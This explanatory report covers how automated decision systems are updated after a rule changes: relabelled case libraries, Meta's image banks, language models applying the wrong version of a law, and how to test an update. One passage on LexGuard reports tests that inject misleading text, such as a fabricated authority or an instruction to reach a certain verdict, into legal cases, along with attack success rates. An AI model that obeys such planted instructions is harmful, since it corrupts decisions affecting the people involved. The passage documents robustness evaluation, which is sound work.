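An institution can also use both models. If staff can identify the cases a change might affect, they can send only those to the prompted model and leave the rest to the classifier. In the example, this would reduce the total to 518 errors, 470 from the classifier and 48 from the prompted model. The arrangement suits a moderation policy that changes for one subject, such as advertisements for medicines. For the income limit, a short program that compares two numbers would be cheaper and more reliable than either model.

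## Can a system be updated by relabelling its stored cases?

Some systems keep a case library of labelled past decisions and consult it for each new case. When the rule changes, staff relabel the affected cases. This is the same work as relabelling training data, but it takes effect with the next decision because nobody has to retrain a model.

The simplest system of this kind uses a nearest-neighbour vote. A program turns each case into a vector, a list of numbers like the embeddings described earlier. For a new case, it finds the k closest stored cases, called neighbours, and gives the outcome most of them have.

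In the benefit program whose income limit rises from $1,500 to $1,800, suppose the vector has only two numbers, income and savings. A new applicant has an income of $1,600 and savings of $2,000. Her distance from a stored case is

√((difference in income)² + (difference in savings)²)

The table shows a library of six cases.

| Stored case | Income | Savings | Distance | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
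| A | $1,550 | $2,100 | 112 | refuse | approve |
| B | $1,450 | $2,000 | 150 | approve | approve |
| C | $1,700 | $1,800 | 224 | refuse | approve |
| D | $1,850 | $2,000 | 250 | refuse | refuse |
| E | $1,400 | $2,200 | 283 | approve | approve |
| F | $1,950 | $2,300 | 461 | refuse | refuse |

With k = 5, the nearest cases, A to E, vote three to two for refusal under the old labels. After the limit rises, staff relabel A and C, whose incomes lie between the old and new limits, from refusal to approval. The same five cases then vote four to one for approval, although the vectors and the program are unchanged.

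The vote is less exact than the rule. For an applicant with an income of $1,810 and the same savings, the five nearest cases are A, B, C, D and F. The old labels give four votes to one for refusal, which is correct. The new labels give three to two for approval, which is wrong because her income is $10 over the new limit. Storing more cases near the limit would reduce such errors. Case libraries are more useful when the outcome depends on wording and tone, as it often does in content moderation.

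### A language model that reads the neighbours

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a moderation system from Meta that uses a small, fine-tuned Llama 3 language model to label requests to generative AI as safe or unsafe. For each request, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with a short explanation. A vote among the four would always tie, so the model reads them and judges which fit the request better.

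The researchers estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. On one dataset unlike the training data, adding 1,691 examples to the library raised the system's score from 0.229 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect. Adding examples can therefore help the system handle unfamiliar content, but this test didn't show whether new labels can override old ones, because none of the old labels had become wrong.

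Another of their experiments is closer to a rule change. They reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model then changed 99.5% of its answers on harmless requests from safe to unsafe, but only 12.3% of its answers on harmful requests from unsafe to safe. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training and to unsafe content the model had memorised. If the same holds for real policy changes, relabelling would work well when a platform bans something new, but the model would keep blocking much of what a relaxed policy allows. However, few revisions declare plainly harmful content safe, so the problem is probably smaller in practice than in this experiment.

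### CaseLaw and its vote

In *Case as Judge* (November 2026), researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu describe CaseLaw, a system that uses no language model at its final step. A model called NoteCap first converts each post, including any images, video and speech, into a structured description. The description contains six to eight fragments copied from the post, a summary of its main claim, its topic and subtopic, and its type of expression, such as a complaint. A second model turns this description into a vector. The researchers trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it, so a policy revision doesn't change a post's description or its vector.

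The system retrieves the 16 stored cases with the highest cosine similarity to the post. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions match. Each stored case has its own threshold and votes only if its similarity reaches that threshold. A case with a threshold of 0.85 can't vote on a post with a similarity of 0.82, even if it is the nearest. Cases whose risk is only implied have higher thresholds, so they influence only very similar posts. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, a person decides.

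With this design, a relabelled case can affect only the posts that have it among their 16 neighbours, whereas editing a policy in a prompt changes the model's input for every post. The fixed description also makes decisions repeatable. The set of five nearest cases never changed between runs with NoteCap, but it changed for 8% to 23% of posts when general-purpose language models wrote the descriptions.

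To test CaseLaw, the researchers collected 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators assigned each post to one of four levels, from safe to high risk. Experts then simulated a policy change by writing four exemptions that lower a post's risk level. These cover emotional posts without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship; constructive views; legal information that doesn't refer to real events; and factual statements about one person. The revised policy changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

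The researchers used 40,000 posts for training and for the library, 5,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for testing. The table gives precision (the share of predictions that were correct) and recall (the share of cases found), which are combined in the F1 score. Both are percentages averaged over the four levels.

| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
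| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Language model with a fixed library | 64.9 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 | 49.8 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points on either measure, while the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG lost between 11 and 14.

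### Did the other systems receive the new labels?

The comparison is fair only if every system could learn from the revised labels. CaseLaw's library had them, and the fixed library kept the old ones. *Case as Judge* does not specify, in its main text or appendix, whether the researchers updated the labels for the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG after the policy changed.

The scores allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a fifth of the test posts changed label, that the four levels are equally common, and that each system did as well as before on the other posts. If its average recall was R before the change and R′ after it, its recall on the affected posts was

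(R′ − 0.8R) / 0.2

This gives 78% for CaseLaw, 22% for the fine-tuned model, 16% for Class-RAG and 9% for the model with the fixed library. A system that still followed the old labels would get an affected post right only if its answer had been wrong under the old policy. That could happen for at most about 23% of affected posts with the fine-tuned model and 21% with Class-RAG. The estimates for both systems are below these limits, so they performed much as they would have without the new labels.

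If the comparison models didn't receive the new labels, the experiment shows that relabelling a library works and that leaving old labels in place lowers scores. It can't show that a library adapts better than a model retrained on the same labels. Before the change, when the comparison was fairer, CaseLaw led the fine-tuned model by about seven points. If retraining had restored the fine-tuned model's earlier scores, CaseLaw's lead after the change would have been about six points instead of more than 17. Its main advantage over retraining would then be speed.

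Class-RAG's result has a second possible explanation. All four exemptions relax the policy, and the language model in Chen and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to follow the new labels for this kind of change. An updated library might therefore have helped Class-RAG very little. A vote avoids this problem because the neighbours' labels alone determine the result.

### Who relabels the library?

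In the experiment, moderators had labelled every post under both policies, so nobody had to search for the affected cases. On a live platform, moderators would have to find them with the similarity and keyword searches described earlier, and *Case as Judge* does not report how many of them these searches find. If a fifth of the labels in a 40,000-case library changed, moderators would have 8,000 to correct. At a minute each, that would take 133 hours, or less than a day for 20 people. They would also have to read the unaffected cases that the searches return.

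The thresholds may also need to change. The researchers set them by testing how each case's vote affected posts with known labels, and some of those labels change with the policy. A case relabelled from high risk to safe may need a different threshold, so moderators would also have to relabel the posts used to set thresholds.

A vote among neighbours can still produce the new label when some stored cases have been missed in relabelling. Suppose all 16 neighbours of a post are affected cases and similar enough to vote, and each has the correct new label with probability q. With two possible labels, the new one wins outright 59% of the time if q is 56%, and ties another 17% of the time. If q is 80%, it wins 99% of the time. These figures assume that the misses are scattered. If the search for affected cases overlooks an unusual slang term, it may miss every stored case that contains it, and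 new posts with that term will keep getting the old label.

A revision can also unbalance the labels in the library. With equal numbers of cases at each level, CaseLaw's average F1 score was 83.8. When the largest group was twice the size of the smallest, the score was 81.8, and at eight times the size it was 69.3. If a library had 40,000 cases spread evenly across four levels, and a revision moved 8,000 of them to the safe level in equal numbers from the other three, the largest group would be about 2.5 times the size of the smallest. Moderators might then have to remove some safe cases or add risky ones. This would be harder for an institution with few past decisions, and CaseLaw scored only 64.0 with a library of 1,000 cases.

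The library also grows as the platform operates. Xiaohongshu stores recent cases separately, and moderators check a sample under the current policy. A batch can enter the library if at least 95% of the sampled labels are correct. This check can miss a narrow rule change. If a revision affects 3% of posts and all of them still have the old label, a batch with no other errors is 97% correct and passes, and the system then counts the outdated labels as votes when it classifies new posts.

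### When the description omits the decisive fact

Relabelling can separate two cases only if their descriptions differ. NoteCap copies the fragments most relevant to a possible violation, but an exemption may depend on a harmless detail, such as the author's statement that she is a counsellor giving legal advice. If the description omits that statement, an exempt post and a prohibited one can have almost the same vector and the same neighbours, in which case no set of labels will give the right answer for both.

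The estimate of 78% for affected posts suggests that the descriptions contained most of the information the four exemptions required. But one exemption depends on whether a statement about a person is factual, which the post may not reveal. Other exemptions could depend on facts outside the post. If Xiaohongshu exempted registered charities, for example, relabelling would require knowing who owns the account, and the description has no field for that.

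Engineers would then have to add the field and recompute the vector of every stored case. They would probably also have to retrain NoteCap if the new information had to come from the post. They could do this because the library keeps the original posts. For the carers' exemption described earlier, a benefit agency would have to contact past applicants instead.

### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta's Media Matching Service banks are a simpler kind of case library. When reviewers judge that an image breaks a policy, Meta can convert it into a hash, a string of data that identifies the image, and store it in a bank. Depending on the bank, Meta's systems may then delete a matching post, add a warning screen or leave it alone. The American digital rights group CDT (2022) observed that Meta published little about these banks. A case before the Oversight Board revealed more about how they work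 and how a single wrong entry can lead to wrong decisions on many posts.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) is about a cartoon that imitates the crest of Colombia's national police and shows officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020, during protests after a police killing. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in an image bank covering criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, although Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, also mistakenly.

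Other users had posted the same cartoon, and Meta removed their posts too. Of the 215 removals that users appealed, reviewers reversed 210, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it kept triggering removals. The removals and successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the Oversight Board selected the case. Meta barred the Board from disclosing the total number of removals.

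The original decision was wrong because the cartoon had never broken Meta's rules. But a label that becomes wrong after a policy change would cause the same problem if appeals corrected individual posts and left the library unchanged. The problem could also be larger, because one revision can make thousands of stored labels wrong on the same day.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images when users often appeal their removal and often win. It also asked Meta to limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it, and to publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy.

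In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to carry out the Board's first two recommendations in part. It described an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement against a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, until someone has reviewed them. For some established image banks, staff already pulled entries with many appeals for possible review within 48 hours. Meta refused to publish error rates broken down by policy, arguing that figures for one part of a larger enforcement system could mislead.

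Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table from June 2026, lists the first recommendation as complete, the second as in progress and the third as closed without action, although an index in Meta's report for the second half of 2025 had already marked the second as complete. That 2025 report also mentions an existing system that flags banks that may be causing wrongful removals. In 2025 the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* called for automatic flagging of large-scale wrongful removals of posts with symbols that hate groups use. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how many wrong entries remain in the banks.

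Alerts based on successful appeals against removals can detect an outdated ban, but only after Meta has removed posts that the new policy allows. They are less useful when a policy becomes stricter. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of permitted images to prevent their removal. If a new policy prohibits one of those images, its entry could keep protecting every copy until staff search the banks.

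## Which version of a rule governs a case from before the change?

Retraining, editing, prompting and relabelling can all get a system to apply a new rule. But the old rule usually still governs some of what happened before the change, so a system that applies the new rule to every case will decide some of them wrongly.

Suppose the amendment raising the benefit program's income limit takes effect on 1 June. A woman with an income of $1,600 applies on 20 June for the March benefit, and the agency decides in September. The limit that governs her claim depends on whether the date of the event (March), the application or the decision counts. The table also shows the result if she had applied on 20 May.

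| Date that counts | Applied 20 May | Applied 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| Event (the month the benefit covers) | Old limit, refuse | Old limit, refuse |
| Application | Old limit, refuse | New limit, approve |
| Decision | New limit, approve | New limit, approve |

Legislatures often use transitional rules to settle which version governs. For example, whether the repeal of the two-child limit applied depended on when the assessment period started. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) explains that Korean amending acts put such rules in a closing addendum that states when the amendment takes effect and to whom it applies. Transitional rules can also preserve the old rule for a stated time, for instance by letting existing claimants keep the old terms for two years.

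A law usually doesn't govern events from before it took effect, a principle called non-retroactivity. On 1 January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced nine statutes on matters such as contracts, property and inheritance. The Supreme People's Court started from this principle but made exceptions. The Code governs earlier events if it better protects people's lawful rights, or if the old law had no provision on the point. It also governs disputes about how someone performed a contract after that date, even if the parties signed it earlier.

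A law may also take effect months after it is published. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that legal databases commonly record one date per provision and treat it as both the publication date and the effective date. A system that relies on such a database could apply a new law too early.

### A preference for newer law

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tests whether language models choose the right version. Its benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The court applied the Civil Code in half of them and the older statutes in the other half. The researchers chose this even split, so it doesn't show how common old-law cases are. Still, Chinese courts applied the old statutes in at least 25,978 judgments issued a year or more after the Code replaced them.

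The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to list the provisions that apply. The score is the number of provisions the model lists in the right version, divided by the number either the court or the model lists. Suppose the court relied on three provisions. A model that lists all three, one in the wrong version, and adds an irrelevant fourth scores two out of four, or 50%.

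All nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. The table shows five of them, at their highest reasoning settings. The last column gives the old-law score after the researchers added a short reminder about dates to the instructions.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
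| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 41.6 |

Each score comes from four samples of 100 cases, but the gaps are far larger than the variation between samples. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where an older statute governed, while the opposite error never exceeded 14%.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge of the old law with two quizzes. In the first, the models read provisions and had to say whether each came from the Civil Code or the statute before it. They answered 88% to 100% of the 50 questions correctly. The second quiz had 16 questions about the transitional rules, and every model scored above 80%. A typical question described a dispute over events before the Code took effect, where no exception applied, and the models had to say whether the old or new law governed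 it.

Both quizzes are much easier than deciding a case. Recognising a provision takes less knowledge than recalling it, and the questions about transitional rules had already identified the decisive event. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force on that date. The best score was 61%. Many wrong answers were wrong only in the label that identifies the version, which GPT-5.4 often left out, so the models may know more than this score suggests.

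### What a reminder can do

The reminder told models to consider the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. It gave no rule for choosing between versions, so the models must already have had some of the knowledge they needed. A longer reminder, which summarised non-retroactivity and its exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B's old-law score further, to 51.2%. It didn't help every model equally, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 15.6%.

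However, the researchers tested the reminders only on old-law cases. A reminder that merely made models favour old law would have produced similar gains on those cases while causing stale errors on new-law cases. Results for newer models, tested without a reminder, show that such a trade-off can happen. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.4% on old-law cases and 78.8% on new-law cases. At low reasoning effort, it scored 40.6% and 68.8%. Reasoning raised the average of the two scores from 45.6% to 54.7%, but lowered the new-law score by ten points. An agency that adds a reminder to its prompt should therefore test it on cases under each version of the rule.

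Extra reasoning seems to help more once a reminder has drawn the model's attention to dates. Without a reminder, the thinking version of Qwen3-80B scored 2.8% on old-law cases, while the ordinary version scored 8.0%. With the longer reminder, the thinking version scored 51.2% and the ordinary version 6.6%.

A Korean test by Jung and colleagues fits this pattern. It gives a model a judgment and a description of a later legal change. The model must then choose when the act and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach a similar conclusion. The question itself makes the model consider dates, and here more reasoning did help. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 5% at minimal reasoning effort to 50% at medium effort on cases under the older norm, and from 60% to 75% on cases under the newer norm.

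### Searching only the law in force

Prior and colleagues tested a stronger remedy, removing the wrong versions before the model reads anything. Their 312 questions about German statutes form three sets. In 115 questions, the answer depends on an amendment that came after the models' training. Another 113 concern earlier events that an old version governs. The remaining 84 also concern earlier events but require several provisions, some of which may apply in their current version.

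The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two kinds of retrieval from a dated collection of statutes. For retrieval, a program took the date of the facts from the question and excluded every version not in force on that date. It then either found the six passages most similar to the question or let the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. Another language model graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome.

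| Questions and model | Memory | Web search | Date filter, similar passages | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Recent amendment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.4 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Earlier events, ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Earlier events, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Earlier events, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
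| Several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Several provisions, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

Filtered retrieval did best for every model on every set. The scores from memory are harder to interpret. They may be too high because many questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can get right by luck. On recent amendments, neither model gave any answer from memory with fully correct reasoning. The scores may also be too low because the prompt told models to rely only on supplied texts and to decline if these were insufficient, but the memory setting supplied none. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about earlier events, and these count as failures even though the model did not apply the wrong law.

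The table also doesn't separate the effect of the date filter from the effect of having the statutes at all. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of their questions, but they give no figures.

Such a drop is likely because successive versions of an article often differ only in one number. Their embeddings are then nearly identical, and a similarity search can't reliably tell them apart. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of article 219 of the French tax code. The standard corporate tax rate in that article was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022.

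Researchers tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law at a stated date. The models averaged 98.3% correct when their search covered all versions of the law and used the date, and 2.7% when it covered only the current text. The low figure was almost inevitable, because the researchers kept only questions that no model answered from memory, and the current text lacked the right value for all but one of them. The high figure is more informative because it shows that a search system can find the right version of a numerical rule almost every time when the question states the relevant date.

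Open web search is less dependable for old cases. ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory on both sets about earlier events. Models with web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a 0-to-1 scale, when the facts dated from before 30 October 2014 than when they were more recent. No other setting showed a significant difference. Prior and colleagues attribute web search's weakness on older facts to search systems that favour fresh pages and so return the current statute. They cite an experiment by Fang and others in which language models ranked the same passage higher when it carried a later publication date.

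### What the wrong version costs

Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions by Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the 1999 version of the Social Security Act, then in force, did not list siblings as heirs. The 2015 version does. A model given the 1999 text produced the same result as the court, but its output favored the sister when it was given the current text.

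To measure the effect across many cases, the researchers gave 13 open models the sections the court had relied on. Each model answered once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text. Language models then graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the standards of the Thai bar examination. In the 428 cases where an amendment had changed the rule, answers based on the current text scored 0.45 points lower. In the 331 cases where only the wording had changed, they scored no lower. One such amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the provision on dividing marital property but kept the shares equal. In cases involving repealed law, where the current text no longer contains the provision, answers based on the current text scored 0.79 points lower.

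The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. An amendment to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act changed a cross-reference to cite one section instead of two, which removed a protection for some buyers of a bankrupt person's property. Anyone comparing versions to find affected cases therefore has to read the small edits too.

The loss of 0.45 points, which seems modest beside the Chinese results, is an average that includes many cases in which the changed rule didn't alter the verdict. Most of the loss was in the quality of the reasoning. Across all amended cases, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time when given the right version of the rule and 57.6% when given the current one. If cases where only the wording had changed contributed nothing to this gap, the gap was about 2.8 percentage points in cases where the rule itself had changed.

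Another reason the gap in verdicts is small is that these models often failed even with the right text. Stronger models had more room to drop, and Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, scored 1.35 points lower when given repealed law. The comparison did not include the leading commercial models, whose scores might fall further with the wrong text.

When the models had to search for the law themselves, restricting the search to versions in force on the decision date improved scores by only 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The search tool limited the gain, because it succeeded just 48% of the time in finding the sections the court had used.

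### Old law or new law?

The German and Chinese results suggest that these errors depend on whether the amendment came before or after the model's training. If it came after, the model applies the old law because it hasn't learned the new one, but if it came before, the model often applies the new law even to events that predate the amendment. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching pattern in what models remember. When asked to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in a given year, models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones.

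Not all the evidence shows a bias towards newer law. The Indian contract-law audit described earlier suggests that chatbots in 2026 may still have been following case law from before a 2018 amendment, even though they should have learned about the amendment in training. Prior and colleagues also call their evidence for the bias "mixed", because the difference between older and more recent facts was significant only with web search. That comparison is a weak test, though. Current law gives the wrong answer in both groups, so a model that always applied it would do equally badly on each.

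The Indian researchers suspected that the models had read more text about one version of the law than the other, which could explain the results from both countries. China's Civil Code probably prompted a lot of commentary, which would lead models to favour the new law there. This remains a conjecture, because none of these studies measured how much text the models had read about each version. Researchers could test it by comparing amendments from the same year that attracted very different amounts of commentary.

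How developers train a model also matters. Without a reminder, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, scored 29.2% on old-law cases, higher than any of the nine models in the main comparison. Its thinking version scored 2.0%. So an institution can't use the date of an amendment alone to predict which way its model will err.

### A filter needs the right date

A date filter works well when a question contains one date and that date decides which version applies, but real files contain many dates. In one of Prior and colleagues' questions, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts on 10 March 2020, and the company later loses €1.2 million. German law at the time limited the auditor's liability to €1 million, and an amendment has since raised the limit to €1.5 million. The limit in force on the date of the auditor's mistake applies, so the company can recover only €1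 million. If the loss occurred after the amendment and a program filtered by the date of the loss, the model would receive the wrong limit and award the full €1.2 million.

A single case can also need several dates. Suppose two Chinese companies signed a contract in 2019, and one missed a delivery deadline in 2022. The old Contract Law would normally govern the contract's validity, while the Civil Code governs the late delivery. A filter with one date for the whole case would remove a provision that the court needs. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes a similar problem with evidence. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent needs the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, even if newer research exists by the time of the trial.

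In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, Fan and colleagues' system correctly used the date of the events to retrieve the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. But the same date filter would remove the law that applies when an exception to non-retroactivity makes the Civil Code govern earlier events.

Filtering by the date of the decision isn't always right either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose versions this way, but some cases in their benchmark cite statutes that were no longer in force when the court ruled. A search limited to law in force on the decision date would exclude those statutes.

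The database may also lack the information needed to choose the date. A collection that holds every version of every article but omits the amending acts may not include the transitional rules. Even when those rules are available, someone has to interpret them, and courts may disagree, as they have over whether India's 2018 amendment covers earlier contracts.

Institutions can handle this by separating the choice of date from the search. For each amendment, a lawyer would record which event determines the version that applies and list any exceptions. The system would then find the date of that event in the case file and retrieve the version for that date. If the file is unclear or an exception might apply, the system could retrieve both versions with the transitional rule and send the case to an official. The benefit agency might need only a form field for the month the benefit covers. A court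 hearing the contract dispute would need a separate date for each issue.

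## How can an institution tell whether an update took hold?

Agencies often check an updated decision model by measuring its accuracy on a sample of claims. In the income-limit example, a model that ignored the new limit was right about 94% of applicants. If an update corrects its decisions for half of the 600 newly eligible people, accuracy rises to 97%, but the agency still wrongly refuses 300 people a year. Another update might get all 600 right but introduce errors on 3.2% of the other applicants, which would also give 97% accuracy. The agency can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model needs more training on the new rule or the update has caused errors on other applicants.

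In published tests, average scores can hide gaps between groups of cases. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, ChatGPT correctly answered all 20 cases on contract formation but only 70% of the cases on amended law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, models scored far higher on new-law cases than on old-law cases.

### A test set in five parts

Scoring five kinds of case separately is more informative. In the table, the new $1,800 limit applies to claims made on or after 1 June, and every applicant meets the program's other conditions.

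| Kind of case | Test for the income limit | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Affected case | Income of $1,600, claim made on 20 June | Approve |
| Similar case that must not flip | Income of $1,850, claim made on 20 June | Refuse |
| Reworded affected case | "I get $900 a month from the bakery and $700 from cleaning", claim made on 20 June | Approve |
| Linked rule | The applicant with $1,600 claims housing benefit, for which recipients of this benefit automatically qualify | Approve |
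| Case the old rule still governs | Income of $1,600, claim made on 20 May and decided in September | Refuse |

The pattern of failures helps locate the problem. A model that still applies the old limit gets only the $1,850 income and the May claim right. A model that applies the new limit to everything fails only on the May claim. If a model fails only on the housing benefit, it has probably learned the new limit but doesn't use it when applying other rules.

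The similar cases should include people with incomes between the two limits who are ineligible for another reason, such as having too much in savings. Otherwise a model that has learned to approve everyone with an income of $1,600 would pass. Testers should also try incomes of exactly $1,500 and $1,800, and a dollar above and below each. They should score these cases separately, because real applicants rarely fall so close to a limit.

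Some of the reworded files should contain an old refusal letter that quotes the $1,500 limit, to check whether old text brings back the old rule. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) ran a comparable test on a small network that had learned an artificial grammar and then stopped using some of its rules after fine-tuning. When given the first half of sequences written under the original grammar, the network completed most of them with the rules it had kept. For the few openings that those rules could not complete, it produced a deleted rule or an invalid structure.

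The agency can check for unintended changes by running the old and updated models on the 9,400 files from last year that the new rule doesn't affect, then having staff read every file where the outputs differ. This doesn't require knowing the right outcomes in advance. Some of the changes will correct earlier mistakes.

A model that receives the rule in its prompt needs a further test, in which only the rule changes. The tester submits the applicant with $1,600 under a limit of $1,800, then $1,500, then an invented $1,550, and finally with no limit in the prompt. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) calls this the decisive control. Its model did well on invented rules that it had not trained on, but the researchers had not yet run this control, so they did not call the result rule-following because the model might have learned a pattern in the test cases.

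### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the model's true error rate on affected cases is p. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the agency therefore needs about 300 affected cases with no failures. If 6% of applications are affected, it has to draw about 5,000 at random, half a year's intake, to get that many. A random sample of 300 applications would contain only about 18 affected cases, and no failures among those 18 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 15%, or 90 wrongful refusals a year.

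The agency can avoid most of this work by selecting files with incomes between the two limits. Last year's applications include about 600 such files, so the agency can use 300 for testing and leave the rest for training.

If the model fails one test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it fails two, to about 6.3/n. One failure in 300 gives a bound of 1.6%. After the engineers correct that failure, the agency needs new cases to test the model again. It can't claim a bound of 1% by rerunning the same 300, because the engineers have now adjusted the model to those cases.

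The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If 300 tests consist of 30 applicants' cases, each worded ten ways, and the model gets all ten versions of a case right or all ten wrong, there are effectively only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. Each of the five kinds of case also needs its own sample, so a 1% bound on each takes 1,500 cases. If a change affects only six people a year, 300 real cases won't exist. Invented cases can reveal faults, but the bound then applies only to invented cases, so it is safer to have an official decide all six claims.

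Testers should score the reason as well as the outcome, since a model can correctly approve an applicant with $1,600 by relying on a made-up limit of $2,000. In the German test by Prior and colleagues, when models answered from memory about recent amendments and reached the right outcome, their reasoning was never fully correct.

### What published test suites cover

LJPCheck, a 2024 test suite, applies functional testing, a method from software engineering, to models that predict Chinese court judgments. Each test examines a particular behaviour, such as legal fairness, that an overall score can hide. The metamorphic tests by Han and colleagues are closer to what an institution needs after a rule change, because they alter the statute.

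*Which Changes Matter?* alters the facts instead. It presents LexGuard, a system built on GPT-5.2 in which one agent argues for the prosecution and another for the defence. Both agents extract facts and propose articles of the criminal code, and a logic solver checks whether the facts meet each article's conditions. The researchers built 8,000 pairs of short cases that differ in details such as an amount, the defendant's intention or whether he surrendered to the police.

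When the change in facts should have changed which articles applied, LexGuard scored 0.770 for naming exactly the right new set, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5.2 on its own. LexGuard also scored higher on a measure called change alignment, 0.835 to 0.743. That measure is harder to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways, and under one of them any change of answer earns credit, even a wrong one.

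In the tests where the answer should stay the same, the researchers added misleading text to the case, such as a fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. LexGuard's prediction stayed the same in 26% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 6%. Both figures are poor, but they are based on little data. The detailed results cover between 30 and 38 pairs for each kind of attack on each dataset, and LexGuard had answered only 5% to 11% correctly before the attack. In one group of 36 pairs, the reported attack success rate of 100% is based on about three cases.

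An agency with a new income limit could use the same design but would need different cases, because misleading instructions test security and the agency's main worry is applicants who narrowly fail to qualify. Changes in an amount most closely resemble a new limit, but the paper's breakdown by type of change includes only 18 of them. LexGuard successfully processed 14. Even with a perfect score on 14 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 19%.

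### Can a language model grade the answers?

A program can compare an outcome with the expected one, but someone has to read the reasons given for it, and an agency may want to give that job to a second language model. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether such a judge notices when an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 replacements among the internet's technical standards, whose publisher records which standard replaced which.

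For each replacement, the researchers wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones. The wrong answer cited the old standard for a date after its replacement. One correct answer cited the new standard, another cited the old standard for a date before its replacement, and the third cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The third detects judges that reject a document merely because a newer related one exists.

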